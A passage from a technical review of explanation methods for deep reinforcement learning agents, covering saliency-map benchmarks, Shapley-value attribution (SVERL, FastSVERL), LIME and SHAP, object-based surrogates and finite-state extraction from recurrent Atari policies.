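| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black fill, occlusion did best on the full value and SARFA did best on the advantage. This follows from their formulas, because occlusion counts a drop in value that all the actions share, but SARFA does not. In the Pac-Man maps that the researchers inspected, SARFA never marked the displayed score, while the other methods often did. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but under the rules of Pac-Man, a player doesn't need it to choose a move. Explaining why a situation is good therefore requires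 a different map from explaining why the agent chose a move.

In the test with noise fill, both methods did worse than a random map on both outputs. Remaking the occlusion maps with grey patches raised the score for full value in this test to 2.98, and SARFA with blur reached 1.12 for advantage. But in the test with black fill, these versions fell to about the level of a random map. Scores also varied widely between states. The score of 3.08, for example, had a standard deviation of 3.2. Breakout was an exception, with LIME doing best on most measures.

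These results also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings with the same kind of test. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on a small set of states and kept the best that took no more than three seconds per map. Even so, no method did well on all four measures.

### Masks trained to pass the test

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask, their trained mask generator, with five other methods in six environments. Explainer, one of the five, is an earlier mask generator designed for image classifiers. Besides deletion and insertion, they measured accuracy, which is how often the agent chooses the same action when it sees only what the mask keeps. The table shows Super Mario, where accuracy varied most between methods, and highway driving, where VisionMask's lead in accuracy over the next-best method was smallest. All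 figures are in per cent.

| Method | Super Mario: accuracy | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highway driving: accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 20.4 | 67.6 | 98.1 | 19.8 | 25.8 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 95.0 | 20.4 | 24.4 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 18.9 | 38.0 | 82.5 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| LIME | 78.7 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 23.6 |
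| SARFA | 16.9 | 55.6 | 21.4 | 97.6 | 20.4 | 25.6 |
| Blur method | 16.9 | 56.4 | 20.2 | 92.7 | 20.9 | 24.7 |

VisionMask had the best result on all three measures in every environment, except that RISE did better on deletion in Super Mario. But in the driving task, VisionMask led SARFA by only about half a percentage point on each measure.

The large differences in accuracy should be interpreted with caution because VisionMask is trained to produce masks that lead the agent to the same action, and the accuracy test measures almost exactly that, with the same fill. The blur method and SARFA only score locations one at a time, and their formulas don't ensure that the scores will work as a mask for the whole frame. In Super Mario, their accuracy was close to the 14% expected from a random choice among seven actions. RISE's maps spread importance almost evenly over the image, so its masks did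 little to hide some parts more than others, yet its accuracy still reached 80.5%.

The fill affects the scores here too. Using black instead of the background colour cut VisionMask's insertion score in Super Mario from 67.5 to 51.7, a drop nearly as large as VisionMask's lead over Explainer. But it improved the deletion score, lowering it from 20.4 to 16.8.

Zuo and colleagues also showed 63 people nine decisions with VisionMask's maps, and over 89% found the maps helpful. This measures opinion, since the participants did not have to predict anything or spot a faulty agent. A few examples in the same paper are closer to evidence of reliance. When the researchers removed a piranha plant that the map had marked, Mario jumped right instead of moving left, and in Seaquest the agent stopped firing once the marked shark was gone. But these are selected examples and don't give a success rate.

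### Saliency across training

A single saliency map may mislead even if an average over many maps is informative. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the saliency that falls on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averages it over a fixed set of frames. Repeating this at intervals during training shows how each object's share changes. Because the frames stay the same, any change must come from the network's weights, not from an object's size or colour.

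The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, saliency for all four algorithms first shifted from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' results had improved much. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

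This difference suggested that changing the colour of the bricks would harm the two value-based algorithms more, and it did. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any algorithm. The difference in brick saliency also appeared with gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps and perturbation maps, so it did not depend on one method.

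A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls, one of which gave no reward. The useless ball still had some saliency. When an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more saliency but sometimes played the useless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

In the third experiment, a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, using both a camera view and readings from its own joints and muscles. When the buttons stayed in place, saliency was higher for the body readings than for vision. In agents trained with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres, the buttons themselves had significantly more saliency. The researchers suggest that the first group had memorised the positions. But the second group performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against the first group's 76.4, so the experiment compares agents that had mastered their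 task with agents that had not.

The brick experiment is the best evidence so far that saliency can predict a failure, because the researchers measured the failure in the agents' results and included a control change. But it compares groups of agents, and the algorithms differ in other ways that could affect robustness. The experiment also doesn't show that a map of one frame correctly explains one move. The method needs someone to label the objects beforehand, and it can't reveal reliance on anything unlabelled.

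### Why altered frames are disputed

Deletion tests, insertion tests and most perturbation maps rest on the assumption that if removing part of the frame changes the output, the agent was relying on that part. Atrey and colleagues object that the game may be unable to produce the altered image, and that training does not guarantee sensible outputs for such images.

In Breakout, blurring the ball creates a smudge that the game never draws, so a changed action may be a reaction to the smudge. Painting the ball black creates a frame like those the agent sees between lives, when no ball is in play, so a changed action may be a correct response to a different situation. An unchanged action is no easier to interpret, since the agent may have recovered the missing information from earlier frames or from another object.

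The benchmark provides evidence that this happens in practice. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely altered frame a higher value than the real one. In their full-value test, every curve ends at 1, the value of the intact frame, but the average area under the curve for black occlusion in Pac-Man was 3.08. If the area is an average over the curve, as the size of the scores suggests, the agent valued partly revealed frames at about three times the real frame. A quick rise in output may therefore mean only that the network gives an unusually high value to a fragment of the game on a black screen.

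Revealing pixels instead of deleting them does not solve this, because the test then starts from the most unnatural frame of all. Using several fills shows when a result depends on the fill, but not which fill is right. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide first what question they want to answer. In Pac-Man, where the background is black, black patches roughly delete objects, so they suit the question of whether an object's presence mattered. The same reasoning favours VisionMask's fills, but someone has to choose them for each game, and a game with a detailed, moving background has no obvious "empty" colour.

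Planting a cue requires no fill, because the right answer is already known. Huber and colleagues doubt that this extends easily to reinforcement learning, where there is no fixed set of labelled images to alter and it is unclear how an agent that plans for later rewards should use an artificial feature. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training their agents to copy an expert, so their result is weaker evidence about agents that learn from reward.

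Changing the game state produces frames drawn by the game itself, but these can be unfamiliar too. An Amidar agent never sees its score jump to random values during normal play, so its early deaths may have been partly due to the unfamiliar frames. A change may also alter more than the experimenter intended. Moving an enemy closer to the player, for example, may block an escape route. The method needs a simulator with adjustable states, although carefully editing the pixels can imitate some changes, such as shifting the bricks in Breakout. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes would not work well for agents with memory, because earlier changes could affect the response to later ones.

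## How can input features be explained for any kind of observation?

Hiding one input feature at a time works for any list of features, but it can miss features that duplicate each other, like the two cars blocking the road in the driving game. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features, whatever the form of the observation. But their formula does not define what hiding a feature means, and the number of combinations doubles with every feature added.

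### How Shapley values divide the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. When an analyst explains an agent, the features are the players and the proceeds are one of the agent's outputs, such as the probability of an action. The analyst needs a function, v(C), that gives this output when the agent has access to only the features in the set C.

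Suppose an agent in a game like Frogger observes the distance to the nearest car and the position of the next log. Its probability of advancing depends on which of these it knows:

| Known features | Probability of advancing |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 |
| Car distance | 0.7 |
| Log position | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Together the two features raise the probability by 0.5. If the agent receives the car distance first, that feature adds 0.3 and the log position then adds 0.2. In the other order, the log position adds 0.1 and the car distance adds 0.4. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.35 for the car distance and 0.15 for the log position. These values add up to the total change of 0.5. Hiding one feature at a time from the full observation would give 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6.

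For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of features that excludes feature i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders of the features in which exactly those in C come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions, or axioms:

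- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes the output gets nothing.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its two shares.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the result with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can form a majority, so each has one third of the power despite the difference in size. Beechey et al. also write that nullity follows from the other three axioms. This is a mistake, because dividing every total equally among all the features would satisfy those three and still give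 credit to a feature that has no effect.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

An agent's action probabilities, the reward it later collects and its estimate of that reward are different quantities, and a feature can matter for one but not another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced a framework called SVERL to distinguish them. The 2025 paper extends SVERL and names behaviour, outcomes and predictions as the three targets of explanation.

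A behaviour explanation divides the probability of an action among the input features. A prediction explanation divides an estimate of the state value, V(s), which may come from the agent or from an observer. An outcome explanation divides the return that the agent actually obtains from a state. To calculate an outcome explanation, the analyst hides features whenever the agent is in that state, lets it act on the remaining features, and gives it full observations in all other states. A feature gets credit only if hiding it changes the agent's actions and those actions change the return.

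A small gridworld from the 2023 paper shows why explaining a prediction does not explain performance. The grid has two columns and two rows of ordinary squares, with the goal one step north of the upper row. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. The best action in every square is to move north.

In the lower left square, the agent observes its horizontal position x and its vertical position y. If neither is known, all four squares are equally likely and the predicted return is 8.5. Learning y first lowers the prediction to 8, a change of −0.5. If x is learned first, the prediction stays at 8.5, and then learning y still changes it by −0.5. The Shapley value is therefore −0.5 for y and 0 for x.

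However, the agent goes north whether or not it knows y, and its return from this square is always 8, so the outcome share of y is zero. The −0.5 reflects only that the lower row is further from the goal, and does not mean that observing y harms the agent.

The 2025 paper compares all three targets in one example, a vehicle that reads road signs giving a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. At the second, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the journey. The rewards are the same as in the gridworld. Direction and distance get equal shares throughout, because either one is enough to identify the junction:

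| Target | Share of each feature, first junction | Share of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines the turn but has no effect on the return. At the second junction, a vehicle without the sign would turn each way half the time and average a return of 4, compared with 9 when it can read the sign. The sign therefore adds 5 to the average return, or 2.5 per feature.

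Explanations of predictions can also miss features that are vital to the outcome. When an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, every game is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero. No square gets any credit for the prediction, even when the agent must block a line of two or lose. In that position, the outcome explanation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks.

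A feature's outcome share can also be negative. In another gridworld from the 2023 paper, the best move is east in one square and north in the others that the agent visits. In the square next to the one where east is best, knowing only the row makes the agent more likely to move east by mistake, so the row coordinate lowers the expected return.

Beechey and colleagues prove that, for behaviour and predictions, a feature's shares average exactly zero across states when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it, so this average cannot show which features matter overall. In the first gridworld, for example, the shares of y are −0.5 in the lower row and 0.5 in the upper row, which cancel out. The 2023 paper has a more useful overall measure, based on how hiding a feature in every state affects the return. In the gridworld with the exceptional square, this measure is 1.43 for the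 horizontal position and 0.64 for the vertical position.

SVERL also covers continuous actions, such as the forces at Hopper's joints, which SARFA and VisionMask can't handle directly. The analyst explains the average force the policy would apply, rather than the probability of an action. Beechey and colleagues give the formulas for this but no worked example.

### Three ways to hide a feature

A policy network needs a complete observation, so it has no defined output when only some features are known. Blurring solves this problem for images. Methods that must work on any kind of observation usually use one of three other rules for removing features.

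The simplest method is a fixed baseline, which replaces each hidden feature with a placeholder such as zero. This takes one run of the network per combination of hidden features, but zero may be a real reading, and an agent trained without such placeholders has not learned to treat it as "unknown". According to Beechey and colleagues, Wäldchen and colleagues trained an agent with hidden features but limited how many could be hidden at once to keep learning stable. Shapley values require every combination, including those with almost all features hidden.

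Independent sampling replaces the missing features with values from other recorded observations, regardless of the known features, and averages the network's outputs. Conditional sampling does the same but uses only observations that agree with the known features. The two methods give the same result when the features are unrelated, but sensor readings are usually related.

Suppose a robot has two height sensors, A and B, which always agree and read "high" half the time. The policy brakes whenever A reads high and ignores B. Both sensors now read high, so the robot brakes. The removal rules divide the credit as follows:

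| Removal rule | Share of sensor A | Share of sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of "low" | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline of "high" | 0 | 0 |
| Independent sampling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With either sampling rule, the probability of braking is 0.5 when both readings are hidden, and knowing A raises it to 1. When only B is known, independent sampling still draws A at random, so the probability stays at 0.5. Conditional sampling instead uses only records in which B reads high, and A reads high in all of them, so the probability is 1.

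Independent sampling therefore shows which input the policy uses, while conditional sampling shows which inputs contain the information behind the decision. Conditional sampling overstates how much the policy relies on B, because the robot would brake with or without it. It would also give the same explanation for a second policy that reads only B. The two policies behave identically as long as the sensors agree, but they would react very differently if sensor A broke.

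Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditional sampling. They prove that conditional sampling produces the policy whose action probabilities are closest to the original policy's, in average squared error, among all policies that use only the known features. Independent sampling may also combine values that can't occur together, such as "high" from A and "low" from B, and the network's response to an impossible observation may mean little. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly, so a rule that gives exactly zero to unused features has little practical advantage.

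*ReShap* (2026) also warns that simple masking may create unfamiliar states and unreliable shares, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) adopts conditional sampling. But the best rule depends on the question. Conditional sampling is needed to find out what information guides the agent in normal use, while an engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails needs independent sampling or, better, a test with the sensor disconnected.

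Both sampling rules also make the explanation depend on where the agent has been. If the robot's sensors had read high 90% of the time, the probability of braking before any sensor reading is known would be 0.9. Only 0.1 would remain to divide between the sensors, even though the policy and the current readings are the same.

### What every combination costs

A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets, and an exact Shapley value needs v(C) for all of them:

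| Observation | Features | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Frogger, four symbols | 4 | 16 |
| Hopper, sensor readings | 11 | 2,048 |
| A room description of 65 words | 65 | About 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Humanoid, sensor readings | 348 | About 5.7 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Atari, four stacked frames | 28,224 | A number with 8,497 digits |

Under conditional sampling, each v(C) is an average over states, so the computation needed for one explanation grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states. Beechey and colleagues calculated exact values for a small version of the puzzle game Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as close to the feasible limit. Multiplying 65,536 subsets by the number of states gives about 11.5 billion terms. Outcome explanations need even more computation, because each subset changes the policy and therefore needs a new estimate of the return.

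Random sampling can replace the full sum. The analyst draws a random order, reveals the features one by one and records how much each changes the output, then averages the results over many orders. With independent sampling and one replacement observation per order, each order takes n + 1 runs of the network. A thousand orders take 12,000 runs for Hopper and about 28 million for an Atari observation, compared with 257 for a blur map. A change of 0.5 divided among 28,224 pixel values also averages less than 0.00002 each, which sampling noise could easily hide. Merging pixels into objects before the calculation reduces the number of runs and makes the average share larger.

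Conditional sampling is also difficult with continuous readings. If a torso height of 1.2503 metres occurs only once in the agent's records, knowing the height identifies the whole observation. The same is true of every joint angle and velocity, so any single feature appears to determine the action. The Shapley formula then gives all the features equal shares, regardless of how the policy uses them. Avoiding this requires a model that estimates which observations are plausible given the known readings, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

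### Learning to predict the shares

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reduce the computation needed by training neural networks to estimate both v(C) and the Shapley values. Their method, FastSVERL, shares the training computation across many states. After training, explaining a new state takes a single run of one network.

To explain behaviour, the method first collects observations while the agent follows its policy, then trains a network to estimate v(C). For each observation, it replaces a random set of features with a placeholder value that never occurs in the game, and trains the network to predict the action probability that the agent produced from the full observation. Unlike the fixed-baseline rule, this method gives placeholders only to the new network, which is trained with them from the start.

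This network can't always be right, because different observations can look the same once some features are hidden. Suppose two equally common observations have the same car distance but different log positions, and the agent advances with probability 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. With the log position hidden, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.7, which is also the value conditional sampling would give.

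A second network learns the shares. It receives a complete observation and an action, and outputs one number φᵢ for each feature. Training draws random sets C and reduces the squared error

[v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²

where ∅ is the empty set and the sum covers the features in C. The shares of the known features should therefore add up to the change that those features produce together. The chance of drawing a particular set is proportional to

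(n − 1) / [(n choose |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|)]

With four features, for example, any given set of one or three is twice as likely to be drawn as any given set of two. These weights make the Shapley values the best solution, provided the shares add up to the correct total.

A final correction divides any remainder equally among the features so that their values add up to the correct total. In the Frogger-like example, the car distance alone raises the probability by 0.3 and the log position alone raises it by 0.1, so a perfectly trained network outputs 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 0.4, but the total change is 0.5. Adding half of the missing 0.1 to each gives 0.35 and 0.15, the exact Shapley values.

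The same procedure explains predictions, with the value estimate in place of the action probability. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return when the agent has only the features in C at the state being explained. Beechey and Şimşek train it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using either new games or the agent's stored experience. They prove that the behaviour and prediction networks reach exact values if training is perfect and the networks are flexible enough, but they have no such proof for the outcome network.

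They tested the method mainly on versions of Mastermind, in which the agent guesses a hidden code and receives clues after each guess. The features are the letters and clues on the board:

| Test | Features | States | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 2 | 7 | Error against exact values for all three targets |
| Mastermind, 2 letters, 2 guesses | 8 | 53 | Error against exact values for all three targets |
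| Mastermind, 3 letters, 3 guesses | 15 | Over 100,000 | Error against exact values for behaviour and predictions |
| Mastermind, 4 letters, 4 guesses | 24 | At least 43 million | Whether training settled |
| Mastermind, 4 letters, 5 guesses | 30 | At least 3.5 billion | Whether training settled |
| Mastermind, 4 letters, 6 guesses | 36 | At least 280 billion | Whether training settled |

In the smallest Mastermind game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks used to explain outcomes. For the outcome shares, the typical error was therefore below 0.1, in a game where each guess carries a penalty of 1. Errors carried over from one network to the next, so shares learned from estimated values of v(C) were less accurate than shares learned from exact values.

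Training did not become slower in the larger games. For behaviour, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the second needed 0.71 to 0.78 million, with no steady increase from 24 to 36 features. In a separate set of grids, the number of states affected training time much more than the number of features did.

However, the results for the three largest games don't show that the shares are correct. Nobody can compute the exact values for 36 features, which have about 69 billion subsets. The second network learns from the first network's estimates, so if those are wrong, it can precisely explain the wrong numbers. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge this and offer only one board as an illustration. The explanation of that board is plausible, because the recent guesses that narrowed down the code had the most influence and the empty rows had almost none.

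They also tried a shortcut that removes the first network. Whenever training requires v(C), the program picks one recorded observation that matches the known features and uses the agent's output for it. Each value is noisy but correct on average. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the training time for behaviour explanations and was as accurate as training on exact values. It saved little time for outcome explanations, where most of the work is estimating returns. The shortcut also requires recorded observations that match the known features, and continuous readings rarely match.

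Explanations also go out of date while an agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent and found that errors rose sharply when the policy changed quickly. Ten or more explanation updates for each policy update kept the errors fairly low.

FastSVERL remains untested on continuous observations, images and deployed systems. Beechey and Şimşek did not compare it with other explanation methods, record the computing time or ask people to use the explanations. Hopper has only 11 features, few enough for FastSVERL, but its continuous readings would rule it out. The Humanoid robot has nearly ten times as many features as the largest game tested.

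### LIME and SHAP

Many analysts use general tools instead of methods designed for agents. Two of the best known are LIME and SHAP. According to Saulières, researchers originally used them to explain classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to an input. LIME used superpixels in the Atari benchmark, but it can also use words or sensor readings.

SHAP is a Python package that approximates Shapley values. Like LIME, one of its algorithms fits a simple additive model to the outputs for different combinations of features, but it weights the combinations so that the solution is the Shapley values. FastSVERL's second network uses the same principle, but it learns to explain many observations at once instead of fitting a new model for each one.

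Researchers have applied SHAP to agents that control traffic lights, drones, docking ships and power grids. This is technically easy because a policy network, like a classifier, turns one input into one output. But an agent's decisions also affect its later inputs and rewards, and SHAP does not account for this. SHAP gives a behaviour explanation when applied to action probabilities and a prediction explanation when applied to the state value, but neither measures how a feature affects the return. The prediction explanation has the same limits as in the gridworld where y had a share of −0.5.

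Beechey and colleagues point out that SHAP also samples hidden features independently of the known ones. For Hopper, it might combine the torso height of an upright robot with the joint angles of a fallen one. The replacement values must come from some collection of observations, and the choice is less obvious for an agent than for a classifier with a fixed dataset. Observations from early training include many situations that the finished policy never reaches. Beechey and colleagues criticise an early study of traffic lights for not specifying this choice.

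Another error is to explain the number of the chosen action instead of its probability. If north is 0, south is 1 and east is 2, the average of north and east is south, which is meaningless. Explaining the probability of one action at a time avoids this. As with blurred frames, an agent with memory may also remember a feature from earlier steps even when it is hidden.

### What the analyst still has to choose

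The Shapley formula works on any list of features. The agent's designer has already defined that list for symbols and sensor readings. For text, however, the analyst must decide whether a feature is a word, a sentence or a whole message, and must find replacements that still make sense when the rest of the text stays the same. None of the experiments with SVERL or FastSVERL used text.

The shares also depend on how the input is divided into a list of features. Suppose the agent that observes a car and a log gets a second sensor that always reports the same car distance as the first. The agent's behaviour and the available information are unchanged, but there are now three features. Under conditional sampling, each car sensor gets a share of about 0.17, and the share of the log position rises from 0.15 to about 0.17. The log now looks as important as either car sensor, although the car distance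 originally had more than twice the log's share. The four axioms hold in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two lists. Treating the duplicate sensors as one feature would restore the original shares, but the analyst has to know that they are duplicates.

Exact numbers can also be misinterpreted. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why a taxi's vertical position contributed more to its performance than its horizontal position, but they had accidentally swapped the two values. They corrected the error in 2025. The explanation had seemed reasonable because it covered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. They now recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses to test, as Atrey and colleagues do for saliency maps.

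## Can images be converted into objects or states before they are explained?

An Atari observation of 28,224 grey values is far too large to compute exact Shapley values for, but the same screen may show only ten objects that matter to a player. Ten objects have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can easily enumerate. If a program first converts the image into a short list of objects, or into one of a limited number of abstract states, the analyst can use methods designed for small inputs.

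To explain an existing agent, an analyst leaves it unchanged and uses the objects only to describe what it does, so any mismatch between the description and the agent is an error in the explanation. A designer can instead train a new agent that acts on the objects directly. If that agent follows readable rules, the rules explain it exactly. As with built-in attention, though, they do not explain the original agent, and the new agent may play worse. Saulières lists 34 works that imitate an agent with a readable model and 54 that train a readable policy from the start.

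### Removing whole objects

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) remove one object at a time instead of blurring one patch. Their program has a small template picture of each kind of object, slides it across the screen and marks the places that match. It then paints over one object with the background colour and runs the network again. The object's saliency is

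w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where a is the chosen action and s₀ is the screen without the object. Suppose moving right has a value of 50 in Ms. Pac-Man. If the value falls to 42 without the cherry, the cherry scores 8. If it rises to 65 without a certain ghost, the ghost scores −15. The squared change in the blur method loses this difference between helpful and harmful objects.

Iyer and colleagues say object saliency takes 2k runs of the network for k objects. But the network only has to run once on the original screen, so k + 1 runs are enough. For ten objects that is 11 runs, compared with 257 for a coarse blur map. Like the blur method, object saliency counts changes that affect every move equally. SARFA's formula would avoid this.

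In a test of the maps, forty people first watched five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three object maps came from the same clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then predicted Pac-Man's next move, half of them from object maps and half from plain screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. In one trial, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep moving down towards the pellets. The maps may therefore help most when an agent's priorities differ from a person's, but the screenshot group did better in another trial.

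### Imitating the agent from a list of objects

Object saliency explains one screen at a time. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) wanted a readable model of the whole policy, so they trained a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent. The agent was Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network that acts on pixels.

The program shrinks the screen to 105×80 pixels and takes the most common colour as the background. It groups touching pixels of the same colour into sprites, the small pictures that make up a game's screen. Each sprite's features are its position and its velocity, which is the change in position since the previous step. A decision tree then learns to predict the agent's action from these features through a series of tests, such as whether the paddle is left of a certain point.

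Sieusahai and Guzdial recorded 25 games per agent, with 0 to 24 idle steps at the start. They tested the tree on held-out parts of these recordings and on five new games with 25 to 29 idle steps. In a harder version, the game repeated the previous action with probability 0.25, which makes play less predictable. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with altered sprites. All figures are percentages.

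| Game | Match, held-out parts | Match, new games | Match, new games with repeated actions | Agent changed its action after sprites changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 54.8 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 46.8 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 69.2 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| Q*bert | 97.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 74.1 |
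| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 99.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| Seaquest | 93.2 | 99.0 | 72.6 | 76.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 98.7 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 95.7 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 58.0 | 76.2 | 86.0 |

On new games, the tree matched the agent 91.8% of the time on average, or 81.7% when actions were randomly repeated. Sieusahai and Guzdial take the first figure as evidence that the tree generalises. Oddly, though, in Space Invaders the tree matched the agent 99.5% of the time on new games but only 78.9% on held-out parts of the old ones. Without random repeats, a game that starts after 25 idle steps may unfold almost exactly like one from the training set, so the results with random repeats are probably a better guide to how well the tree generalises.

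Demon Attack and Boxing violate the assumption that each sprite has one colour and a simple animation. A boxer's moving arm produces many different shapes, and the program treats each as a new sprite. Sieusahai and Guzdial also blame the lack of features that describe one object relative to another. Without them, the tree has to learn to recognise an opponent just to the player's right separately for each part of the ring.

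A high match rate can also hide failures on rare actions. If an agent stands still on 90 frames out of 100, a tree that always predicts standing still matches it 90% of the time but explains none of its moves. The first three levels of the Breakout tree deal with the paddle's position and motion, and one of their rules is to keep moving left when already moving left. This rule matches many frames but doesn't explain why the agent first moved left. Sieusahai and Guzdial do not report how the tree compares with simply repeating the last action, or what score it would get if it played the game itself.

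They did check whether the tree and the agent depend on the same objects. They ranked the sprites by Shapley value, which a fast algorithm can calculate exactly for decision trees, and took the top 10%. They then replaced these sprites' features with values from other recorded states, chose the replacement that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original action, and showed the agent the altered screen. For this search they used a group of 100 trees instead of one. The agent changed its action 72% of the time on average. This is useful evidence because the search did not use the agent, but there was no comparison with unimportant sprites, and altering any large object might often change the action. A high match rate also did not guarantee a high score on this test. In Asterix the tree matched 95.7% of the agent's actions in ordinary new games, but the agent changed its action in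 only 40.6% of the altered states.

### What the object list can leave out

Sieusahai and Guzdial offer a proof that their conversion is one-to-one and so loses no information. But their algorithm skips every pixel of the background colour, so two frames that differ only in that colour give the same list of sprites. If a game darkened the sky before an attack and the agent moved because of the darker sky, the tree would have to attribute the move to something else.

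Templates leave out more, because the program finds only objects that someone has supplied a picture of. A set of templates for the ball, paddle and bricks would miss the hint pixels that the cheating agents of Greydanus and colleagues relied on, so the resulting object map could give no sign of the cheating. Grouping pixels by colour would probably detect the hint as an extra sprite. An analyst can look for omissions by erasing everything the detector did not list and checking whether the agent still acts the same way, although this again creates frames the game never draws.

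### Compressing observations and memory into codes

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) presents another approach, which doesn't require naming objects. It was developed for agents with memory. Neither a sprite list nor a saliency map shows what such an agent's memory vector stores.

Koul and colleagues train two small networks, one on the features that the agent extracts from its observations and one on its memory vectors. Each network learns to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1. Both networks are then inserted into the agent, so that all its features and memory vectors pass through these layers. If the modified agent plays worse, it is trained to reproduce the original agent's action probabilities.

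They then let the agent play and record which memory code follows each pair of memory and observation codes. This gives a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action, and the current state and next observation code determine the next state. A memory code of 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but only 380 occurred in Pong with one setting. A standard algorithm then merged equivalent states, leaving four.

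On artificial tasks where the smallest correct machine was known, the method recovered it in 11 of 12 settings. The Atari results below cover four settings per game:

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States after merging | Observation codes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
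| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Bowling machine has only one observation code, so the agent ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves. The Freeway agent always moves up. In Pong, each observation code leads to the same action regardless of the previous state, so the agent doesn't use its memory.

In Breakout, the modified agent lost nearly half of the original score because it missed a rare action. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue. This moment is so uncommon in the training data that the codes did not preserve it, and the agent waited until the game timed out.

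The codes work for any kind of observation, because the small networks receive only lists of numbers. But a code such as "observation 7" has no evident meaning, and Koul and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) tried to interpret the codes in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They found that merging states makes this harder, since one state of the smallest Pong machine covers frames that look quite different to a person. They therefore kept the full machine, without merging states, collapsed stretches in which only one next state is possible, and studied the decision points, where the observation affects which state comes next.

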